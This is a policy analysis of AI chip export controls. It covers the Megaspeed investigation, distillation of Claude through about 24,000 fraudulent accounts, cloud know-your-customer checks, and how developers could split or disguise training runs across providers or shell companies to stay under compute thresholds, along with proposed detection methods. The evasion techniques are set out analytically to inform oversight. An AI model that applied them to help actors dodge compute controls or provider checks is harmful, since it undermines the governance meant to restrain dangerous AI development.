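Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Its LinkedIn profile lists two to ten employees. Yet trade records show that a sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology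 between June 2024 and February 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies 'illegal transfer of AI chips' to China* reports.

Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and put their total value at $13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion), as reported in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the total also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it isn't the amount Megaspeed spent on chips.

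According to the records, Megaspeed bought servers from Aivres, a California manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. The records also list about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Some of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems.

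Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system, roughly what a rack of 72 Blackwell chips might cost, although the published accounts don't give the number of chips in each system. If each system was such a rack, the 440 systems would hold nearly 32,000 chips, about 90 times the remote-access rule's threshold. The deposit is odd for a rental, because a customer who puts down close to the full price of the machines takes on much of the risk a buyer would.

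None of this proves a crime. The records don't identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, and they don't show any hardware reaching China.

Megaspeed is accused of physically moving chips to China, which would be smuggling, and of buying chips to serve Chinese customers over the internet. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of a New York Times investigation from 2025, says that remote service was not necessarily illegal but could have been if Megaspeed had imported the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. Location checks could have done a good deal to settle whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, but they could not have settled whether it bought chips to serve Chinese customers remotely.

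As of early December 2026, no charges against Megaspeed had been reported. According to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's site the next month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, citing a risk of diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof in court. Suppliers need a license to send American technology to a listed company, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

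Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Police there questioned Alice Huang, a former head of the company who is not related to Jensen Huang. They released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says in The Standard's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia have all inspected its sites and confirmed there was no evidence of illegal transfers. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He added that no company can stop smuggling alone.

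Two reports suggest otherwise, though neither is conclusive. The New York Times reported that shipments of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, continued for eight months after the no-sale listing. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If so, restricted chips reached China, but the data center's link to Huang doesn't establish that they came through Megaspeed.

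Governments have also had trouble tracing end users. In late November 2026, Singapore was still working with American officials to identify them. Wong said that Singapore had asked the Americans for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

### Copying a model through false accounts

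A developer that can't rent enough chips may still be able to buy answers from a model that somebody else trained on them. In distillation, the developer sends a strong "teacher" model a large set of questions, collects the answers and trains its own "student" model to reproduce them. If the teacher answers a question *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

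loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. A developer that owns the larger model can also train on the probability that model gave to every possible token. An outside customer usually gets only the finished text, so its model needs more examples to learn the same amount.

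In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models, which it does not sell in China, through more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month, saying that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through third parties that disguised where the requests came from.

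These are accusations by competitors. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, but an outsider can't check that without the logs. It is also hard to tell how much the copying helped. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens of answers, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. That is far less than the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, but a lot for fine-tuning. DeepSeek's share would be only 150 million tokens, which could teach a model a few skills but can hardly account for all its abilities.

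Training on the answers takes very little compute. For a student with 200 billion parameters, the formula for training compute gives

6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^10 ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. A customer renting 758 H100s, just over the remote-access rule's limit, could finish in about 18 hours.

Chip-level verification doesn't help here, because the chips that produce the answers are in the AI company's own data centers or its cloud provider's, where they should be, and are running inference, as their owner expects. Usage limits on each account don't help much either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The AI company has to notice that the accounts belong together, for example because they share a payment method, send requests at coordinated times or ask suspiciously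 similar questions.

### What a provider can find out about its customer

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to establish who its customer is, who owns the customer and what the service is for. Banks have carried out these checks for decades. A cloud provider could check the customer's identity, its ultimate owners, where the money comes from, the stated purpose, and whether the actual use fits that purpose.

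Apex is a good test case because The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* describes much of its paperwork. An identity check would have found a properly registered Singapore company with named directors and a large international auditor, and an ownership check would have traced it through a Cayman Islands holding company to Alibaba. Both facts were in corporate records, so Megaspeed could have found them quickly if it didn't already know them.

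The other checks raise harder questions. The payments were enormous. Apex described its business as "providing procurement activities", which suggests that it was buying computing power for someone else. A careful provider would have asked who that was. Alibaba might have wanted the chips for its own models, but it also runs a large cloud business and could have rented them to others. Only the pattern of use could help a provider tell which was happening, and even then it might see one large training run without knowing whose model it was.

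KYC checks would therefore have revealed Alibaba but perhaps not the end user. American law at the time was generally understood to allow Alibaba to rent chips abroad, so honest answers to every question might still have led to an ordinary contract. Checks on customers are useful only if there is a rule about which customers to refuse or report.

Public accounts of who owned and ran Megaspeed are also confusing. Nvidia said in 2025 that the company had no Chinese shareholders. This could be true even though a Chinese company created it, because owners can sell their shares. Hindustan Times, citing the BBC, says that Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in November 2023, Znews describes her as chief executive in June 2024, and Megaspeed says that she left in August 2025. She may have held different posts at different times, but a provider would still need to find out, and to check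 again each year.

### The 50 percent rule

A company on the Entity List can own subsidiaries that aren't on it. Under the traditional approach, a supplier that searched the list for such a subsidiary wouldn't find it and could usually go ahead with the sale. The affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in September 2025, would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

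National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how to count ownership stakes. The stakes of different listed companies add up, so the rule covers a business if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. The rule also covers companies owned indirectly. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the rule covers C because it covers B, even though the listed company's share of C is only a quarter.

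The test concerns ownership, not control. A listed company with 49 percent of the shares and most of the board seats would pass, and so would a lender. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex as security, which gave Apex a claim on them if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. That claim could give Apex a good deal of influence without making it a shareholder.

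The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, until November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce with China. On that day the bureau extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, when the truce is also due to end. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the bureau has not withdrawn or revised the rule, so it will take effect again automatically unless the bureau acts. Suppliers still have to follow up warning signs about ownership and keep records, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises.

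The suspension matters for Megaspeed, whose 2024 accounts show subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States. The six companies listed alongside Megaspeed are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so the Indonesian and Australian subsidiaries appear to be outside the listing. If Megaspeed still owns at least half of each, the affiliates rule would cover them from January. The rule applies only to foreign companies, so it would not cover the American subsidiary.

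### American attempts to require cloud KYC

The first American plan for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in cloud computing was a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to conceal themselves. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

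President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI in October 2023. It told the department to propose that American providers report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, initially defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their own customers. Without that provision, an American provider could have checked a reseller in Singapore thoroughly and learned nothing about the company in Shanghai using the chips.

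In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised the department on how to use this for export control. They argued that cloud access is easier to control than chips, because a provider can see how much a customer uses and stop the service at any time, while an exported chip is out of reach. They wanted detailed checks only on customers above a high threshold. They also wanted restrictions to cover only listed companies at first, not everyone in China, because a broad ban might push customers to foreign providers and encourage China to build its own chips.

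They also anticipated that customers would split their work to stay below the threshold. They recommended that providers report every six months how much compute customers in each region were buying, and that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names are on both. It would catch a developer that rented from two providers under the same name, but not one that used a different shell company for each, unless the providers had already found the common owner.

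The Commerce Department published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, so the department still had a basis for requiring identity checks. The rule now in force that comes closest to a cloud KYC duty is the remote-access rule, which requires chip suppliers to obtain a data center's checks on its customers. The Remote Access Security Act could lead to a direct duty on cloud providers if Congress passes it.

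The threshold has fallen sharply. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost almost $140 million, which only a handful of developers could afford. Renting 758 H100s for a year at the same rate would cost about $13 million, so the remote-access rule applies to many more customers.

These proposals do little about false accounts with AI companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* covers companies that rent out computing power but leaves out services that sell access to finished models. For now, AI companies decide for themselves how carefully to check who is using their models.

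### What banks have learned

International standards against money laundering require banks to verify identities, keep records and act against illicit payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* offers this as a precedent for cloud providers. Banks also have to look out for structuring, as a cloud provider would.

The evidence on how well these checks work is discouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, the firms should have asked for proof of identity. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent didn't ask for any identity documents. Reminding firms of the rules made little difference. Firms in well-known tax havens complied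 more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of laundered money. The checks could still be useful, since nobody can count the criminals they deter. But after decades of effort, a great deal of laundering evidently continues, and shell companies, which the checks were supposed to expose, remain easy to get.

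Few companies rent hundreds of advanced chips, so cloud providers have far fewer customers to check than banks do and can spend days on each. A large training run also lasts for weeks, so a provider that becomes suspicious halfway through can still stop it, whereas a bank may have only hours before the money is transferred elsewhere.

In other ways, cloud providers are worse off than banks, which have shared payment systems, a long history of reporting to financial intelligence units and heavy fines if they fail to comply. Cloud companies have little of this, and no standard way to tell one another about a bad customer. A court also cannot freeze compute that someone has already used. If the customer has finished training and copied the weights, closing the account achieves very little.

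Know-your-customer (KYC) checks will probably work fairly well against a restricted company that rents openly through a subsidiary, but they will work badly against a patient one that sets up a front with its own directors, bank account and plausible business. The checks are still worth having, because the rentals on record by Tencent, INF Tech and Alibaba's subsidiary were not especially well hidden. But that was partly because the rentals were legal, and customers who need to hide will presumably try harder.

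### Cost, privacy and small providers

Cost is a weak objection to investigating who owns a customer that makes large rentals. If a thorough investigation cost $50,000, that would be about 0.4 percent of the $13 million a year it costs to rent 758 H100s. The percentage would rise quickly for smaller customers, which is a good reason to have a size threshold.

Small providers have a stronger objection, because compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. A cloud company with 1,000 H100s would take in about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip per hour if it rented out every chip all the time. Three compliance staff at $150,000 each would cost it 2.6 percent of that revenue, while the same expense would be a negligible share of Amazon's or Microsoft's. However, exempting companies with few employees would be a mistake, since Megaspeed listed no more than ten. Exempting small amounts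 of computing power, whoever sells it, and letting small providers share a checking service would be fairer.

Big companies don't necessarily do the checks well either. After Nvidia testified behind closed doors in December 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic of Nvidia, but the company also seems to have seen room for improvement. It had announced a new post of chief compliance officer earlier that week, and its board has set up a committee on export controls.

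Heim and Egan argue that controls on cloud computing need not come at the expense of privacy, because providers already record compute use for billing. This is right about the amount of compute, but less convincing about ownership records or providers comparing customer lists. A competitor or foreign government could learn a lot about unannounced projects from a list of who is renting how many chips. Limiting the checks to very large customers would at least exempt individuals and most businesses.

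AI companies can't draw the line so easily for their models. The accounts in Anthropic's complaint looked like those of ordinary users, so an identity check that reliably caught them would have to apply to ordinary users too. Millions of people would have to show a passport or similar document to use a chatbot, and criminals would soon sell verified accounts. A company can instead look for groups of accounts that behave alike and ask for documents only from the accounts it suspects. This is less intrusive at first, but the company still has to analyze how all its customers use the model, and some of the customers it flags will be innocent.

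## Can separate groups of chips be made to act as one cluster?

Even a provider that checks its customers carefully sees only the chips it rents out, and most rules are based on the number of chips in one data center or operations in one training run. These checks and rules work well as long as a developer has to put all its chips in one place. Until recently, every developer of a large model had to do this, but newer training methods are making it less necessary.

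### Why training normally needs one cluster

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After every batch, the copies combine the changes they calculated, so they all start the next batch with the same weights. Each time, every copy has to send out about as much data as the model itself contains.

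The model in the earlier example has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. If the developer processes 10 million tokens at each step, training takes a million steps, and ten thousand H100s complete a step about every three seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the model produces 400 gigabytes of changes per step. In a modern data center, these changes move over thousands of links, each carrying 400 gigabits a second or more. A single connection of 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of home broadband, would need almost nine hours to send one copy's changes from a single three-second step.

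Large models also don't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide the model itself. One chip can run the first few layers and pass its results to the next chip, or several chips can share a single layer and combine their partial results on every forward and backward pass. Seferis and Fist note that sharing a layer depends on fast links even more than data parallelism does. A single site is also more practical because technicians can repair everything in one building and, according to Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, chips that share memory tolerate breakdowns better.

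### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training lets each copy of the model work alone for longer. In the basic version, *k* sites start from the same weights *w*. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, which changes the weights by some amount Δ. The sites then average their changes and start again from the result:

new *w* = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / *k*.

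Sites can exchange data once every *H* training steps instead of after every step, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of *H*. The best-known methods of this kind belong to the DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") family, the first of which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Rahman describes a 2025 version that merges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so that chips spend less time waiting. A 2026 version lets sites send data at different times, use different kinds of chips and carry on when some of them fail.

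Early DiLoCo experiments cut communication about 500-fold. In the example, this would reduce the data each copy sends over the whole run from 400 petabytes to 800 terabytes. Developers can also compress each exchange, though this makes the changes slightly inaccurate. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, was trained with exchanges compressed 146-fold, with negligible loss of quality. If both savings held for the larger model, each copy would send only about 5.5 terabytes.

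Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, needs the most communication between chips. Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread across separate groups of chips. In reinforcement learning, for example, chips that generate attempts at a problem can work alone for some time before they need updated weights.

### What dispersion costs

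Spreading a training run across several sites wastes some of the computation, and Rahman estimates the separate losses. Between exchanges, the sites' copies of the model drift apart, and each site corrects its own copy without using what the others have learned. The loss from drift grows with the logarithm of the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion parameters, taking ten times as many steps lowers efficiency by about 5 percentage points. In the runs Rahman modeled, the total loss from drift was between 2 and 10 percent. The loss from compression is about 1 percent.

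Averaging many copies of a model usually causes a much larger loss. Training searches for weights that give low error. Two copies may find different sets of weights that each do so, but the average of those sets may give higher error. Rahman's estimates of the loss from averaging range from 10 to 85 percent. The loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger.

The remaining shares multiply:

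efficiency = (1 − drift loss) × (1 − compression loss) × (1 − averaging loss).

Losses of 5, 1 and 40 percent reduce efficiency to about 0.56, so the developer needs nearly 1.8 times as much chip time as it would in one cluster.

Small sites are also limited by memory. If each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, the model must be small. For any amount of training compute there is a best balance between model size and the amount of data, so a developer with small sites ends up training a small model on too much data. A moderate excess does no harm, because developers often choose smaller models anyway to make inference cheaper, but a large excess wastes much of the compute. The developer can instead divide one copy among several sites, but the sites then have to exchange results during every training step, and compressing those results reduces accuracy.

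Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over connections of 100 megabits a second would cost about three times as much as the same run in one place. No commercial developer would pay that without a reason, such as being unable to get a large cluster lawfully.

### The published record

The experiments are much smaller than the runs that regulators worry about. Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight H100s each. Covenant-72B, which separate participants trained together over the internet, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman described it as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type as of May 2026. Companies could use these methods internally without publishing anything, so there may have been larger runs.

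Covenant-72B matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, with substantially less training text. Its chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so slow connections did not delay the run much. The table compares Covenant-72B with well-known models, using the training totals that Rahman quotes. The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
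|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 138 |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably wider. Covenant-72B's training compute was also only about a twentieth of the EU's legal threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. A customer with 758 H100s in one place, just over the remote-access rule's limit, could do the same amount of arithmetic in 18 days.

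The gap will offer less protection over time because training methods keep getting more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Seferis and Fist cite, a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B after about four years, even if nobody trained a larger model over the internet.

### Ordinary reasons to join sites

Most people who want distant chips to work together aren't trying to hide anything. The biggest clusters are running out of electricity, cooling and floor space at a single location. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes new "scale-across" networks that join buildings, campuses or even regions. Google has introduced a network design called Virgo for AI work that exceeds the space and power of one data center, and Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical links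 for the same purpose. These networks are very fast, but signals unavoidably take time to cover long distances, so methods that need fewer exchanges are useful to Google as well. Rahman mentions a 2025 study that sketched a network of 23 large data centers, with 4,800 km of fiber and 10 gigawatts of power.

Training across separate sites can also limit the disruption from breakdowns. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. In ordinary training, every chip may have to wait while staff replace a broken one. A method that lets the other sites keep working saves money, even when one company owns all the sites. For universities or small companies that can't afford a large cluster, pooling chips may be the only way to train a sizable model.

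A regulator therefore can't treat data passing between two AI sites as a sign of wrongdoing. Such traffic will become even weaker evidence as the large companies connect more of their buildings.

### Three ways to split or disguise a run

Seferis and Fist distinguish three types of compute structuring. Sequential splitting is the simplest and cheapest, because each job continues from the previous job's partly trained weights and the training hardly changes. It has always been possible, since developers routinely save their weights and resume later. In parallel splitting, several accounts or providers each train a copy of the model and occasionally merge the results, which depends on low-communication training. The third type disguises training as something else, such as inference or weather forecasting. A developer can also combine the types.

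### How cloud providers might detect it

The detection method that Seferis and Fist propose rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to host frontier training.
- Providers can record basic facts about each job without reading the customer's code or data. These include the hardware, the duration, the speed of the links between servers, the data coming in and going out, and the energy used.
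- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers can report large jobs to one another or to a central body, with a code in place of the customer's name.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. Most large training runs take around 100 days.

The method first screens individual jobs. If the customer doesn't declare a job as training, the provider checks its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of its internal links. If all three are above their set levels, the provider treats the job as training. If only one or two are, it treats the job as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening total operations at 10^24, because a structured run may consist of many smaller jobs.

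Next, the provider or central body totals each customer's flagged jobs in three ways: jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. The customer faces an inspection if any total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

The method would add up the two jobs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP from the earlier example, and the total would trigger an inspection. The speed test would also catch them, and splitting the run into more consecutive jobs wouldn't help the developer, because it doesn't slow the run down. To complete 10^26 FLOP in three years, a developer has to average about 10^18 operations a second, which takes about 2,600 H100s at the rate assumed throughout. By the time a slower run finished, other developers would long since have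 trained better models.

### Why they think it would work

Seferis and Fist judge detection "probably both feasible and practical", mainly because providers already keep most of the necessary records. Disguises are also less useful against this method than against the classifiers described earlier, because they can only add activity. A customer can surround training with fake web traffic, but the training still needs the same number of operations. The customer can also slow the job down, but that delays the training, which is what the regulator wants.

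Parallel runs have to exchange data. Seferis and Fist argue that even after a thousandfold reduction, they would still exchange large amounts at regular intervals. A normal training job has little reason to communicate with the outside world, so a job that looks like training but keeps sending data elsewhere would stand out.

They also accept many false alarms. They assume that unnecessary inspections would not cost too much, because there are so few providers and so few customers who can spend $100 million on a training run.

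All of this only argues how such a system should behave. Seferis and Fist did not try their method on a provider's records, and they say that public collections of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training. Their confidence about sequential splitting still seems justified, at least when the jobs belong to one known customer, because the method needs only addition.

### Where it fails

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their approach would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication, because nothing in the traffic would link them. Some models consist of many "experts" that each handle part of the work. Researchers have trained experts separately and joined them at the end with some fine-tuning, though nobody has shown that this works at frontier scale. Detection would be harder still if each part could be small, so a run split into a hundred equal jobs would be much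 harder to find than one split into ten.

Compression has already brought training closer to that point. Seferis and Fist would set the alarm for data exchange a few orders of magnitude below what ordinary training sends. In the example with 200 billion parameters, ordinary training sends 400 petabytes, so an alarm set three orders of magnitude lower would go off at 400 terabytes. The early DiLoCo methods would set it off by sending 800 terabytes, but compression like Covenant-72B's would reduce the total to about 5.5 terabytes, well below the alarm level. The regulator could lower that level, but the alarm could then also go off when a company backs up its data to a second site, which can easily involve sending a few terabytes.

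Rahman is much more pessimistic about monitoring traffic than Seferis and Fist. He rates monitoring by internet companies as very weak, because nearly all traffic is encrypted and its volume, which is still visible, could pass for ordinary use. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since an internet company sees only a stream of data from a building, whereas a cloud provider also knows that the machines sending it are AI chips running hard for weeks. The cloud provider clearly has better information, but only about chips it rents out. Rahman is concerned with a developer that owns its chips and so has no cloud provider to report it.

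The method also adds up jobs by customer, so a developer that rents through several shell companies can defeat it. Regular exchanges might still reveal that parallel jobs are related, but consecutive jobs need only one transfer of weights between them.

The screening would also flag a large chatbot service as potential training every day of the year, because meeting any one of the three measures is enough. Inspectors would then have to use workload classification to separate big inference customers from hidden training. Big inference customers far outnumber developers who train frontier models, so false alarms are probably a greater burden than Seferis and Fist assume.

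The assumption about time holds up better. A long run becomes pointless when a competitor can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest sensible run, with yearly growth rates for hardware, software and investment:

*T* = 1 / (*g* for hardware + *g* for software + *g* for investment).

At recent rates, *T* is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that greatly slowed all three rates, it would be about two years. Developers under strict regulation would therefore have reason to train for longer, though a run of three years or more would still be too slow to keep up. This limit doesn't apply to a developer that doesn't care about keeping up. If a certain level of ability is dangerous, a model that reaches it late is still dangerous, and the delay helps only if governments use the time to prepare.

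### Do fewer than ten providers matter?

Seferis and Fist don't list the providers and say the precise number isn't important. They rely on the cost of frontier training and on research into the growing dominance of the largest cloud companies. Whether "fewer than ten" is right depends on which training runs a regulator wants to catch.

Under their own 18-month limit, a provider could host a run of 10^26 FLOP with about 5,300 H100s. The Japanese cloud company in Tencent's deal offered 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, and Megaspeed may have ordered a similar number of Blackwell chips. Neither company is among the giants that people usually have in mind. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 530 H100s, so the small cloud company in the last section, which has 1,000, could host one.

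The assumption also defines a provider too narrowly. It counts only companies that could host an entire frontier run, but the purpose of parallel structuring is to split a run among several that couldn't. As low-communication training improves, smaller providers become relevant. Many of the largest developers also run on their own chips, so reports from cloud companies wouldn't cover them unless the law required them to report on themselves.

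The assumption was reasonable for the frontier runs that Seferis and Fist had in view, but it is almost certainly wrong for a rule with the remote-access rule's limit of 758 H100s. The method could still work, but with many providers it would need a central body. Ten providers could share information in pairs, because there would be only 45 pairs, whereas a hundred providers would have 4,950. The central body would have to cover providers in countries that may not want to cooperate. Seferis and Fist see international coordination as the main obstacle even with a few providers.

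### How large a run could stay hidden?

Rahman's simulator suggests that a determined developer could train models above every existing legal threshold by using separate groups of chips, each too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The cost would rise steeply with the size of the run.

The estimate extrapolates well beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. Covenant-72B is a useful check and did better than several of the simulator's assumptions, but it used about a hundredth of the compute of the runs in question. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The formula that converts lost efficiency into model quality could also be wrong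 in either direction at that scale.

Some of the simulator's assumptions favor the evader: there is enough good training text, the run can last up to two years, and no site falls behind. At the top of the range, enough text means tens of trillions of words and word-pieces that the model hasn't seen before, and the risk of discovery grows with every month of the run. Rahman argues that shorter runs would still pass the thresholds and that known techniques can deal with slow sites. Better methods could also make the real cost lower than his estimate.

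Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposed the strict treaty that the study tests and so has an interest in showing that controls need to be tight. But Rahman also finds faults in that treaty. The treaty would define a reportable cluster by computing speed alone, and Rahman recommends counting memory too, because each site needs enough memory to hold a model.

For the largest runs, keeping the project secret would be harder than the engineering. Someone would have to buy, install and repair chips at many sites without staff, suppliers or neighbors talking, and without the payments attracting attention. A government could perhaps manage that, but a private company probably couldn't for long at frontier scale, though it might for a run just over the EU's threshold.

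### Does "linked data centers" reach unconnected providers?

The remote-access rule's limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the physical or digital network between them must let them operate together. The rule's wording, as quoted by WilmerHale, is "as a unified whole".

Suppose a restricted customer rents 500 H100s from each of three providers in different countries, and the providers have no dealings with one another. Each rental comes to about 7.9 million TPP, well under the limit of 12 million, but together they total nearly 24 million. Whether anyone needs a license depends on whether the three data centers are linked.

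The customer's use resembles what the definition describes in some ways. If the customer trains one model across all three sites, the sites share a workload and hold copies of the same weights. The internet connection between them is also a digital link, which the definition includes.

But the definition describes the facilities, and here only the customer's software makes them act together. If an ordinary internet connection were enough, every data center would be linked to every other, and the word would exclude nothing. "Balancing workloads" normally means that an operator moves jobs to wherever it has room, which these three providers cannot do for one another. The phrase "as a unified whole" also suggests common management. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule adds their sites together. The wording is therefore better read as covering one operator's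 network, and perhaps partners that have joined their systems, but not unconnected providers that share a customer.

| Arrangement | Are the data centers "linked"? |
|---|---|
| One operator runs two buildings as a single system | Yes |
| Two companies join their networks and share jobs | Probably |
| One operator has two sites that share nothing, and a customer uses both | Doubtful |
| Unconnected providers each host part of one training run | Probably not |
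| Unconnected providers host consecutive stages of one run | Almost certainly not |

Even if a court took the broader view, the rule's knowledge requirement would be an obstacle. National Law Review (2026) lists the records that suppliers should get from a data center, and none of them cover where else a customer rents chips. A provider in Japan could answer every question honestly without knowing about the chips in Brazil.

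The bureau could close this gap by setting the limit per customer instead of per group of data centers, counting everything a company and its affiliates use anywhere toward one total. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a similar allowance for chip buyers. No provider can calculate this total alone, so the bureau would have to either collect reports from all providers or require large restricted customers to declare their other rentals and punish false declarations. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up use as key subjects for public comment.

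A company can also rent from several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips. A per-customer limit would cover a restricted company that ran three unrelated projects at three sites. That may be acceptable for a rule meant to limit total access to computing power, but it would be too broad for a rule aimed at large training runs.

### What location reports add

Suppose a region has 1,000 small AI sites, and 20 of them are secretly training one model together. If every chip responds to its landmark on time, the regulator gets an accurate map showing that the chips at all 1,000 sites are where they were declared to be, but nothing on it distinguishes the 20 sites from the other 980.

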